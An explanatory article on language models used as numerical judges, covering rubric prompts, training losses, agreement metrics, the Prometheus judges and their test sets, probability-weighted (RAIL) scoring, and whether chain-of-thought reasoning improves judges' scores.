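# Language models as numerical judges: regression-aware training, chain-of-thought reasoning and the reliability of scores

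## How a language model gives a score, and how the score is checked

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that people prompt or train to assess a text, most often one written by another language model. Its output is usually a score, such as a number from 1 to 5, or a choice between two texts. The practice spread in 2023, when chatbots had begun to write long free-form answers that no simple program could mark. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they can give low scores to good answers that are worded differently. Human raters can recognise such answers, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using strong language models instead and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". In the paper's tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest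 model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

That result concerned choices between two answers. Giving a number is instead regression, which means predicting a quantity, and some wrong predictions are much closer to the right answer than others. But language models produce text, and the usual way of training them ignores which digits are close to each other.

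### One grading call

To grade a response, a language model needs a prompt. The prompt in *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) contains four things: the user's instruction, the response to be graded, a reference answer that deserves a 5, and a rubric. The rubric names one criterion, such as whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The published template then instructs the model to write feedback, followed by a fixed marker and a whole-number score.

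*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measures how much these parts of the prompt matter. Ten people and GPT-4 graded four chatbots' answers to 200 instructions, and GPT-4 then graded them again with parts of its prompt removed. With the full prompt, the correlation between GPT-4's grades and the people's was 0.732, where 1 would be perfect. It fell to 0.696 without the rubric, to 0.683 without written reasoning and to 0.566 without the reference answer. A plausible reason for the last drop is that without a reference answer, the judge has to solve the problem itself.

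The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. It generates text by computing a probability for every token that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It generates any reasoning before the score, called its chain of thought (CoT), in the same way. Since each new token depends on everything before it, different reasoning can lead to a different score.

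*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) trains its judge to write "So the overall score is" just before the score. The model's probabilities for the tokens "1" to "5" at that point form the score distribution. Suppose the model puts 0.05 on "1", 0.10 on "2", 0.20 on "3", 0.40 on "4" and 0.25 on "5". The usual practice is to keep one digit and discard the rest of the distribution. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, returns the mode, a 4. Random sampling returns a 4 40% of the time and a 1 5% of the time, so the same response can get different grades on different runs. Another option is to report the probability-weighted mean, here 3.7, which uses the whole distribution.

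### Scoring one response or comparing two

The call just described is pointwise judging, in which the judge sees one response and scores it. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for both, and its pointwise template uses a scale of 1 to 10.

In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, as Zheng and colleagues note. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when someone changes the judge model. However, they show how well a model performs as well as how it ranks. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) gives the example of GPT-4's rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between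 two anonymous chatbots. The rating places GPT-4 above models with lower ratings, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 makes things up 1% of the time or 50%.

The same judge can also give different results in the two formats. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of answers that people had already voted on. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 picked the answer people preferred in 79.9% of pairs when it saw both answers together, but gave that answer the higher score in only 68.0% when it scored each one separately. Ties probably account for part of that gap, since a pair counts as a miss when both answers get the same score.

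Scores from judges serve two main purposes. One is benchmarking, where a model's published result is the average score of many graded answers. Benchmarks often convert pairwise verdicts into such a number too. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a procedure in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 350 prompts with an older baseline model's answers, judging each pair in both orders. A win counts as 10, a tie as 5 and a loss as 0, and decisive wins and losses are counted three times. The average is the model's score.

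Scores are also used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to its model card, prometheus-eval's *prometheus 7b v2.0* can be used as a judge for both purposes. Bad scores mislead people who read benchmark results and, when used as rewards, change the next model.

### What the usual training loss leaves out

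People can turn a general language model into a specialised judge by fine-tuning it, that is, by continuing its training on examples of graded responses. The standard objective is cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x with the correct score y*, the loss on the score token is

loss = −log p(y* | x),

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Nothing else enters the formula. If the true score is 1, then, as Chiang and colleagues point out, probability placed on "5" costs the same as probability placed on "2".

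Suppose two judges both give the correct score, "1", a probability of 0.6. The first puts the remaining 0.4 on "2", and the second puts it on "5". Both have a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, so they count as equally good in training. But the mean of the first judge's score distribution is 1.4, with a squared error of 0.16, while the mean of the second's is 2.6, with a squared error of 2.56, which is 16 times as large.

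With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising cross-entropy produces probabilities that match the true frequencies of the scores, and these can be used to compute a mean, a median or any other summary. Real judges learn from limited data, however, and when they put probability on wrong scores, cross-entropy ignores how far those scores are from the correct one. If the judge also learns to write reasoning, the same loss applies to every token of that reasoning, and the score is only a single token at the end.

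### Measures of agreement

Researchers check a judge by comparing its scores with reference scores for the same responses. Most papers on numerical judges report correlations. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the judge's score and the reference score for response i, and ā and b̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks in place of scores. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of responses, counts the pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total (common variants adjust for ties).

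The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the reference score. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large gaps more weight than MAE does.

Cohen's kappa treats scores as categories and corrects for agreement by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the formula as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If a judge and a person each pass 80% of essays, they would agree on 68% by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.375. Like cross-entropy, this basic form of kappa counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by four.

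These measures can rank the same judges in opposite orders. In the invented example below, people and two judges score five responses from 1 to 10.

| | Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | RMSE | MAE | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 | | | | | | |
| Judge A | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.09 |
| Judge B | 3, 2, 5, 7, 8 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

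Judge A's scores are two points too high every time, yet all three of its correlations are perfect. Judge B's scores are much closer to the human scores, but all three of its correlations are lower. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that a prediction with the highest possible Pearson's r keeps it when multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant. Judge A would therefore work for ranking five chatbots, but it would be useless with a pass mark of 7, because it would pass answers that people scored 5.

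Judge A lacks calibration, the agreement between a judge's output and what people observe. A judge's scores are calibrated if the responses it grades 7 get about a 7 from people on average. Its probabilities are calibrated if the scores it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same thing again, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would have perfect test-retest reliability and the largest possible position bias.

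### Prometheus and its training data

Prometheus and Prometheus 2 are the standard examples of judges trained with cross-entropy. Kim and colleagues built the first because GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, was closed-source, expensive, and changed versions outside its users' control. They estimated that using it to grade four model families at four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000.

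Feedback Collection, a training set for a language-model judge, began with 50 rubrics that researchers wrote by hand. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, it then wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback justifying each score. The set has 100,000 graded responses, with 20,000 for each score so that the judge would not learn to favour some scores over others.

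For Feedback Collection, GPT-4 wrote each response to fit a score given in the prompt, such as a 2, rather than scoring a response that already existed. The "true" scores are therefore targets, which GPT-4 may have hit more or less well. When GPT-4 later graded responses from the same procedure in the ordinary way, its grades correlated with the targets at only about 0.74.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, on this data. The models learned to write the feedback before the score. On new responses generated by the same procedure, the larger version reached a correlation of 0.860, well above GPT-4's. The researchers call this natural because, unlike GPT-4, their model had been trained on this kind of data.

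Prometheus 2 adds pairwise judging. Kim and colleagues paired up the five responses to each instruction, giving ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in all, and had GPT-4 write a comparison for each pair. They trained one model to score and another to compare, then combined the two models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to make a single judge that does both. For the 7-billion-parameter version, merging raised the scores' correlation with GPT-4's from 0.537 for the scoring-only model to 0.666 on one test set, but lowered it from 0.561 to 0.548 on another. When each judge graded the same responses three times with random sampling, reliability depended mostly on the size of the underlying model, and training did little to improve it.

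### Where the reference scores come from

Research on numerical judges mostly uses the same four test sets, which the Prometheus papers adapted or created for scores from 1 to 5. Only one of the four has reference scores from people.

| Test set | Contents | Source of the reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 1,000 responses to 200 instructions, made in the same way as Feedback Collection | The target score in the prompt from which GPT-4 wrote the response |
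| Vicuna Bench | 320 chatbot responses to 80 single prompts | GPT-4 or another proprietary model |
| MT Bench | 320 chatbot responses to 80 multi-turn prompts | GPT-4 or another proprietary model |
| FLASK | 2,000 chatbot responses to 200 prompts, with rubrics for 12 skills | People, and separately GPT-4 and another proprietary model |

The pointwise version of MT Bench uses the same 80 questions as the original benchmark, but its reference scores come from a model. These scores are easy to confuse with the original's well-known 3,000 expert votes, which are choices between two answers.

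A high correlation on the first three sets therefore shows that a judge resembles GPT-4, or gives the scores GPT-4 was aiming for. It is weaker evidence that the judge agrees with people. In the Prometheus 2 tests, the correlation between GPT-4 and people on FLASK was 0.679. If a judge correlated with GPT-4 at 0.9 on the same responses, its correlation with people could be anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.93. In practice, the difference between a judge's correlations with GPT-4 and with people is smaller than the low end of that range would imply. The larger Prometheus 2 model correlated at 0.659 with GPT-4 on FLASK and at 0.555 with people.

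The first Prometheus paper compared the model's scores directly with people's, and its abstract reports a correlation of 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4. The comparison covered only 45 responses and left out coding and mathematics. With that sample size, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus, which is too wide to separate the two judges. On the much larger FLASK set, the same Prometheus model's correlation with people was 0.449. GPT-4's correlation was also lower there, but it fell by less, so the 45 responses were probably easy to score.

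FLASK is thus the most informative of the four, but its human scores have faults. Ye and colleagues found that their raters leaned towards the middle of the scale and that the more technical items tired them. Later papers are also vague about which FLASK scores they use. Chiang and colleagues report a single FLASK correlation without specifying the reference, and Zhang and colleagues describe the targets on FLASK, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench as averages of ratings "from humans or GPT-4". It is therefore unclear whether the FLASK results in either paper measure agreement with people.

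RewardBench is a common test of pairwise judging. It contains 2,981 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

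## Averaging the model's score probabilities: G-Eval and RAIL

Researchers were averaging judges' possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, before anyone had shown that this average was the right number to report. An early example is *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft method for grading summaries and chatbot replies with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Its prompt describes the task and one criterion, such as coherence. The model uses this description to write a short list of evaluation steps, which becomes part of the prompt for every text, and the judge answers with only a score. The paper calls the list a chain of thought, but it contains general instructions (read the article, compare the summary with it, give a score) and no reasoning about any particular text.

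Liu and colleagues saw two problems with taking that score at face value. On some tasks one digit, such as 3, dominated, so the scores barely varied and correlated poorly with people's. The models also returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many texts with the same score. The remedy was to report the probability-weighted mean instead:

score = Σ p(s) · s.

G-Eval could do this directly with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4's token probabilities at the time. For GPT-4, G-Eval therefore sampled 20 answers to the same prompt and used each score's share of the answers as its probability. If 12 answers are 4 and 8 are 3, the final score is 3.6.

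On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings for four qualities, the weighting raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's rose only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, and its Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to how Kendall's τ handles ties. RAIL has the same side effect, as its results with Prometheus 2 show below.

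The weighted sum is still in use. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) computes its judges' scores this way, and so does *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which has GPT-4o rate other models' answers from 0 to 100. But finer scores are not necessarily better, and G-Eval's reasons for averaging don't show whether the mean is better than, say, the median.

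### Which number to report

That depends on how the error will be measured. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an idea from statistics that reached machine translation in the early 2000s, makes this precise. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) give the general rule in *It's MBR All the Way Down*. For an input x, let p(y | x) be the model's probability for the output y, and let L(y, v) be the loss from reporting v when y is correct. The risk of reporting v is its expected loss,

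R(v) = Σ p(y | x) · L(y, v),

and the rule is to report the v with the lowest risk. In translation, y and v are whole sentences. Nobody can sum over all possible sentences, so a system samples some and picks the one that agrees best with the others.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to scores in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* and called the result RAIL. The problem is much easier with numbers because the best v has a simple formula for the common error measures.

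Under exact match, the loss is 0 if v equals y and 1 otherwise. The risk is then 1 − p(v | x), which is lowest for the most probable score, the mode. Greedy decoding is therefore the right method if all that matters is how often the judge's score is exactly right. The same is true of self-consistency, which samples several reasoned answers and keeps the most frequent one. Bertsch and colleagues show that self-consistency is minimum Bayes risk decoding with exact match as the measure.

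Under absolute error, the loss is |y − v|. If v moves up slightly, it gets further from every score below it and closer to every score above it, so the risk changes at the rate P(y < v) − P(y > v). Moving up reduces the risk as long as more of the probability lies above v than below it. The risk is therefore lowest at the median, where at most half of the probability lies on either side.

Under squared error, the loss is (y − v)². If μ is the mean of the score distribution, the risk can be rewritten as

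R(v) = Var(y) + (v − μ)².

The variance doesn't depend on v, and the second term is zero only when v = μ, so the mean is optimal. It is also optimal for a ranking measure whose penalty for putting two texts in the wrong order is proportional to the difference between their true scores. Zhang and colleagues add that the mean true score, given what the judge has seen, maximises Pearson's r.

Lukasik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a product review that reads "This keybord is suitable for fast typers". Suppose a model guessing the star rating gives a probability of 0.3 to 1 star, 0.3 to 3 stars and 0.4 to 5 stars. The mode is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. The expected errors are:

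| Reported rating | Chance of not matching exactly | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 0.60 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

Each statistic has the best result in its own column. The mean is never an exact match here, since no reviewer can give 3.2 stars. The mode has more than twice the squared error of the other two, because there is a 0.6 probability that the rating is lower than the mode.

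All of these errors are averages over the model's own probabilities. If the review actually comes from a delighted customer, 5 was the better answer. RAIL summarizes the model's distribution as well as possible, but it can't correct a wrong one. Lukasik and colleagues justify using the model's probabilities by noting that cross-entropy training recovers the true ones under ideal conditions, but they accept that real models may not achieve this.

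### Sampling, enumeration and temperature

There are two ways to get the score distribution that RAIL needs. One is sampling, where the model answers several times and we take the mean or median of the answers. The other is enumeration, where we fix a list of candidate scores, look up the model's probability for each, and compute the mean or median from those probabilities.

For a judge that gives whole scores from 1 to 5, enumeration is exact because the list contains every allowed score. It also takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes all five probabilities when it is about to write the score. Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, rate RAIL as computationally demanding, but they are referring to targets such as 3.7, which require either many samples or a grid of candidates. They also object that the probabilities belong to strings of text, so the result can depend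 on how the model splits numbers into tokens and on which candidates are in the grid. Tokenization can affect judges that give whole scores too. On a scale of 1 to 10, some models write "10" as "1" followed by "0", and a program that looks only at the first token would count those 10s as 1s. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) points out a related problem with greedy decoding, which is that on a scale of 0 to 100, the most probable first token need not begin the most probable number.

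A grid can also miss the model's most probable scores. Lukasik and colleagues give an extreme example on a scale of 0 to 5, in which a model concentrates its probability in a narrow region around 0.7 and spreads the small remainder evenly. A grid from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 has no point inside that region, so all the candidates get equal probability and enumeration returns 2.5, even though nearly all samples would fall close to 0.7.

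The other choice is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1/4, the keyboard probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 become about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.61, and the mean rises from 3.2 to 3.84. As the temperature falls from 1 toward zero, the result moves from the plain average toward the mode, which is the score greedy decoding gives. Lukasik and colleagues can adjust the temperature after sampling by drawing samples at temperature 1 and weighting each one by its probability raised to the power 1/T − 1, which is the third power for a temperature of 1/4. If the model's probabilities were correct and samples unlimited, no adjustment would be necessary.

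### Results on similarity scores and star ratings

Lukasik and colleagues tested RAIL on two tasks, with 1,500 examples of each. In the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STSB), the model estimates how similar people found two sentences, from 0 to 5. In the other task, it reads an Amazon review and predicts the number of stars. The models were PaLM-2 and FLAN-T5, two families from Google, and they received no training on either task and wrote no reasoning. The results for three sizes of PaLM-2, with 16 samples and a temperature of 1/4, were:

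| | Smallest | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSB, RMSE with greedy decoding | 1.078 | 0.685 | 0.628 |
| STSB, RMSE with RAIL (mean) | 1.028 | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| STSB, entropy of the answers | 1.141 | 1.055 | 0.976 |
| Amazon, MAE with greedy decoding | 0.495 | 0.301 | 0.294 |
| Amazon, MAE with RAIL (median) | 0.474 | 0.285 | 0.291 |
| Amazon, entropy of the answers | 1.064 | 0.753 | 0.361 |

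RAIL had the lower error in all six comparisons, though not by much. A temperature of 1/4 was also a poor choice for STSB. For the large model, the plain mean of samples at temperature 1 had an RMSE of 0.580, more than doubling the improvement over greedy decoding achieved at 1/4. Choosing the temperature on a third of the data and testing it on the rest gave an RMSE of 0.578, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.002.

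For the large PaLM-2 on STSB, Pearson's r rose from 0.909 with greedy decoding to 0.923 with the mean at temperature 1, so the rest of the distribution evidently held information about similarity that the top answer left out. Averaging can also reduce squared error just by keeping predictions away from the ends of the scale, even if the model's scores are uninformative. That effect alone would not explain the higher correlation, because moving every prediction towards the middle by the same proportion leaves r unchanged.

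Lukasik and colleagues report that the benefit shrinks as models grow. On the Amazon reviews, the reduction in error falls from 0.021 for the smallest model to 0.016 for the middle one and 0.003 for the largest. With plain samples at temperature 1, the largest model's median did slightly worse than greedy decoding, at 0.298 against 0.294. On STSB, the reductions also shrink at the fixed temperature of 1/4, from 0.050 to 0.036 to 0.018. With a tuned temperature they are 0.080, 0.044 and 0.050, so the largest model gains slightly more than the middle one.

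Entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, seems to explain this better than size does. A model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, and its mode, median and mean are identical, so RAIL doesn't change its score. The large PaLM-2 had close to zero entropy on Amazon reviews, but on STSB its answers varied almost as much as the smallest model's. A bigger judge will therefore gain little from RAIL if it nearly always puts almost all its probability on one score, whether or not that score is correct.

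The FLAN-T5 tests compared the two ways of getting the distribution, with 11 evenly spaced candidates for enumeration:

| STSB, RMSE | FLAN-T5 Small | FLAN-T5 Large | FLAN-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.102 | 0.675 | 0.713 |
| Enumeration | 1.551 | 0.640 | 0.741 |
| Sampling | 1.508 | 0.611 | 0.676 |

Sampling was best each time. For FLAN-T5 XL, the biggest of the three, enumeration was worse than greedy decoding, so averaging over a grid is not a safe default. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that samples cover the high-probability regions better than a grid does, as in the example of the model that favours 0.7. This would fit the XL result, but they don't test the explanation directly.

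### Is RAIL a free lunch for judges?

Neither task involved a rubric or written feedback, so the results leave open how much RAIL helps a judge like Prometheus 2. Zhang and colleagues applied it to several such judges for their work on REAL. The judge writes its reasoning as usual, and the program then computes the mean of the score distribution in place of taking a single digit. They describe the result as a "free-lunch" improvement in Pearson and Spearman correlation. It does come without any further training, and their own results allow a check of the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, the correlations (times 100) changed as follows:

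| Test set | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 84.5 → 85.3 | 84.7 → 85.3 | 76.5 → 72.9 |
| FLASK | 51.2 → 52.5 | 49.3 → 51.4 | 40.5 → 39.2 |
| Vicuna Bench | 48.8 → 51.0 | 48.0 → 51.3 | 41.1 → 40.3 |
| MT Bench | 51.9 → 53.8 | 48.3 → 51.1 | 39.2 → 38.9 |
| Average | 59.1 → 60.7 | 57.6 → 59.8 | 49.3 → 47.8 |

On every test set, Pearson and Spearman rise and Kendall falls. The same paper reports results for two other models without specialised judge training, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, the second after a 100-step warm-up because the original could not keep to the answer format. Across the three models and four test sets, Pearson rises in 11 of 12 cases and stays the same in the other. Spearman rises in 10 cases and Kendall in only 2.

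Ties probably explain much of the fall in Kendall. The usual version, called tau-b, is

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(n − t_J)(n − t_R)],

where n is the number of pairs of responses, C and D are the numbers of pairs that the judge puts in the right and wrong order, and t_J and t_R are the numbers of pairs to which the judge and the reference give equal scores. Whenever the judge ties a pair, the denominator shrinks. A judge that gives whole scores ties many pairs, and tau-b in effect excuses it from ordering them.

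Suppose the reference scores contain no ties, and out of every 100 pairs a judge orders 60 correctly, orders 10 wrongly and ties 30. Its tau-b is 50/√(70 × 100), or about 0.60. If the judge instead reports mean scores, and these break all 30 ties, 18 correctly and 12 wrongly, tau-b drops to 56/100, or 0.56, even though the ties were broken better than chance. The judge would have to get about 20 of the 30 right to keep tau-b at 0.60. Tau-a, a simpler version that divides by the total number of pairs, rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

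Ties in the reference scores also lower the highest tau-b that a judge can reach with averaged scores. If the five scores are equally common, as the design of Feedback Bench implies, about a fifth of all pairs have equal reference scores. A judge whose means are all different then can't get above √0.8, or about 0.89, even if it orders every other pair correctly, while a judge that gives whole scores can match the ties and reach 1. Prometheus 2's Kendall correlation also falls furthest on Feedback Bench.

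The appropriate version depends on the use. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, studied judges that select training data by keeping the best response to each prompt. With scores from 1 to 5, between 60% and 66% of prompts had a tie for first place, so the choice among the tied responses was random. For this use, they recommend tau-a or the share of prompts where the judge picks a top response, and advise against tau-b. They used only greedy scores but note that weighting by probability would make the scores nearly continuous. Someone selecting data this way would probably want the means, regardless of the effect on tau-b. If the judge only has to sort responses into five grades, ties are legitimate answers and finer scores add little.

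Ties explain the two drops in Spearman correlation less well. Those drops were from 31.8 to 29.9 for Mistral on MT Bench and from 46.5 to 46.1 for Qwen3-8B on Vicuna Bench. In those cases, the extra detail in the means may have been noise.

The size of the benefit also varies a great deal between models. For Qwen3-8B, the average Pearson correlation rose only from 0.436 to 0.437. For a Mistral judge that Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned with cross-entropy on its own reasoning, the average was 0.521 when the model wrote its score and 0.617 when they took the mean. With RAIL on Mistral without fine-tuning or reasoning, the average was just 0.247. One possible cause is that an untrained model puts some of its probability on tokens that aren't scores. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "4" and the rest to words, the plain weighted sum is 2.4, which looks like a low score. Dividing by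 the total probability of the valid scores corrects this, but it doesn't help a model whose probabilities carry little information about quality. For such a model, it is better to train on the RAIL mean itself, as RAFT does.

### When the API hides the probabilities

Many people use judges through an API that returns the model's text but may not return its probabilities. The workaround is still to ask several times and average the answers, as in G-Eval. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimates its score distribution in the same way, with 20 answers at temperature 1. The temperature must be above zero, since otherwise the answers will be nearly identical and their average will just be the mode.

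Fewer answers can be enough. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) score the responses in BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with detailed criteria for each task and scores from people. They compared one greedy score with three ways of combining five sampled scores. The correlations with people were:

| | Greedy | Majority vote | Median | Mean |
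|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The mean also performed best when Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria, the reference answer or both from the prompt. They suggest that a mean can express a judge's uncertainty between 4 and 5 as 4.5, while a vote or a median of five whole scores has to be one or the other. GPT-4o did almost as well without written reasoning, at 0.664. Each answer is then only a few tokens long, so generating five takes little compute.

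A small sample does add noise. In the keyboard example, the standard deviation of the rating is about 1.66, so the mean of five samples would typically miss the true mean of 3.2 by about 0.74, and the mean of 20 by about 0.37. This noise matters more for the grade of a single response than for a benchmark average, where such errors largely cancel out. Lukasik and colleagues found that even two samples gave the large PaLM-2 a slightly lower error on STSB than greedy decoding, 0.624 against 0.628. The error fell to 0.603 with eight samples and 0.598 with sixteen, so most of the improvement came within the first eight.

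When the judge writes reasoning before it scores, repeated sampling also shows how much the score varies with the reasoning. The score probabilities at the end of one chain of thought show only how unsure the judge is after that chain. Chiang and colleagues found that Prometheus 2's correlations rose as they averaged its scores over more chains of thought, so some of its error came from variation in the reasoning it sampled.

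## The judgment distribution study: what reasoning does to an untrained judge's scores

This dependence on the sampled reasoning fits poorly with the common belief that LLM judges score better if they reason first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that they scored worse in most of its scoring tests. The belief dates from 2023 and rests largely on two studies from that year. Neither study compared one reasoned score with one unreasoned score, so the conflict is smaller than it looks.

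### What the 2023 studies compared

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 verdicts, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. This fell to 6 with a "chain-of-thought" prompt, and to 3 with a reference answer that GPT-4 had written beforehand.

But the default prompt also told GPT-4 to write a short explanation before its verdict. The chain-of-thought prompt added an instruction to solve the problem independently before looking for mistakes. The experiment therefore had no condition without reasoning. It shows that solving a maths problem first is better than commenting on other people's solutions to it, though ten questions is very few.

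One of the paper's examples shows how the commentary can go wrong. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. GPT-4 had to judge two answers, $115 and $295. It correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but it added them up to $295 and chose that answer. When the researchers asked it the question separately, it got $280.

The second study did include a condition without reasoning. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, who later co-wrote TRACT, used ChatGPT to rate summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies from a dataset called Topical-Chat. They tried four ways of asking for the rating. Averaged over the four qualities in each dataset, the Pearson correlations with human ratings were:

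| What the prompt asked for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Only a score | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A score, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The prompt in the last row asks for a chain of thought in the usual sense, and it has the highest correlations. But in the third row the model writes the score first, so the explanation can't influence it. That prompt still achieves 85% of the improvement on SummEval and 59% on Topical-Chat. In the second row, ChatGPT mostly replied with a bare number anyway. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the wording of the request. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain. They found no significant difference between explaining before the score and explaining after it, and recommended either.

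Each rating in the table is also an average of 20 sampled answers, which in the last row come from 20 different chains of thought. Few people who cite the result as a reason to let a judge reason run their judge 20 times on each text.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that a single answer without reasoning, at temperature 0, beat the best chain-of-thought setup they could tune on SummEval. That setup averaged several samples, and chain of thought did improve with more of them. *ReIFE* (2024) tested 25 models with 15 evaluation procedures and found that how much a procedure helps can depend on the model, with weaker models gaining more from elaborate procedures.

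### Four judges, with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues separated whether the judge reasons from how the program reads its score, two choices that earlier work had mixed together. They tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B, on RewardBench and the original MT-Bench with its human votes. A judge is correct on a pair of responses if it prefers the one that the label favours.

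The study tested the judges in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scored each response from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher score won. In pairwise scoring, the judge received both responses and scored each. In pairwise ranking, it gave only a verdict. For each format, the researchers ran the judge with and without a chain of thought, and took either the mode or the mean of its judgment distribution.

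The mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. This is good evidence for the RAIL rule on accuracy on pairs, even though the rule was derived for squared error. But the mean does not always do better. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries from 1 to 10, one answer at temperature 0 had a Kendall correlation of 0.428 with expert ratings, and the average of ten sampled answers had a correlation of 0.389. On a scale of 1 to 5, averaging raised the correlation from 0.339 to 0.397. Kendall's treatment of ties may explain part of the difference, and ten samples give only a rough estimate of the mean.

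More surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues used the mean, judges in the two scoring formats were more accurate without a chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B in pointwise scoring on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%. It also makes the judge much cheaper to run.

Pairwise ranking was the exception, as the smaller judges relied on their reasoning there. This may be because ranking requires more work before the first token of the verdict. When a judge scores responses separately, it only has to form an impression of each one and the program compares the scores, but a ranking judge has to compare the responses itself, which a small model may not manage in a single step. This would fit the finding in *ReIFE* that weaker models benefit more from elaborate procedures, but Wang and colleagues' data don't establish the cause.

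Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that matter here. They used only one chain-of-thought prompt in each setting, so a different prompt might have worked better. They also didn't average over many chains, so their "mean" with reasoning is the mean after one particular chain.

### Ties and risk-averse scores

Part of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. If a tie earns half a point, accuracy rises whenever the judge breaks more than half of its ties correctly.

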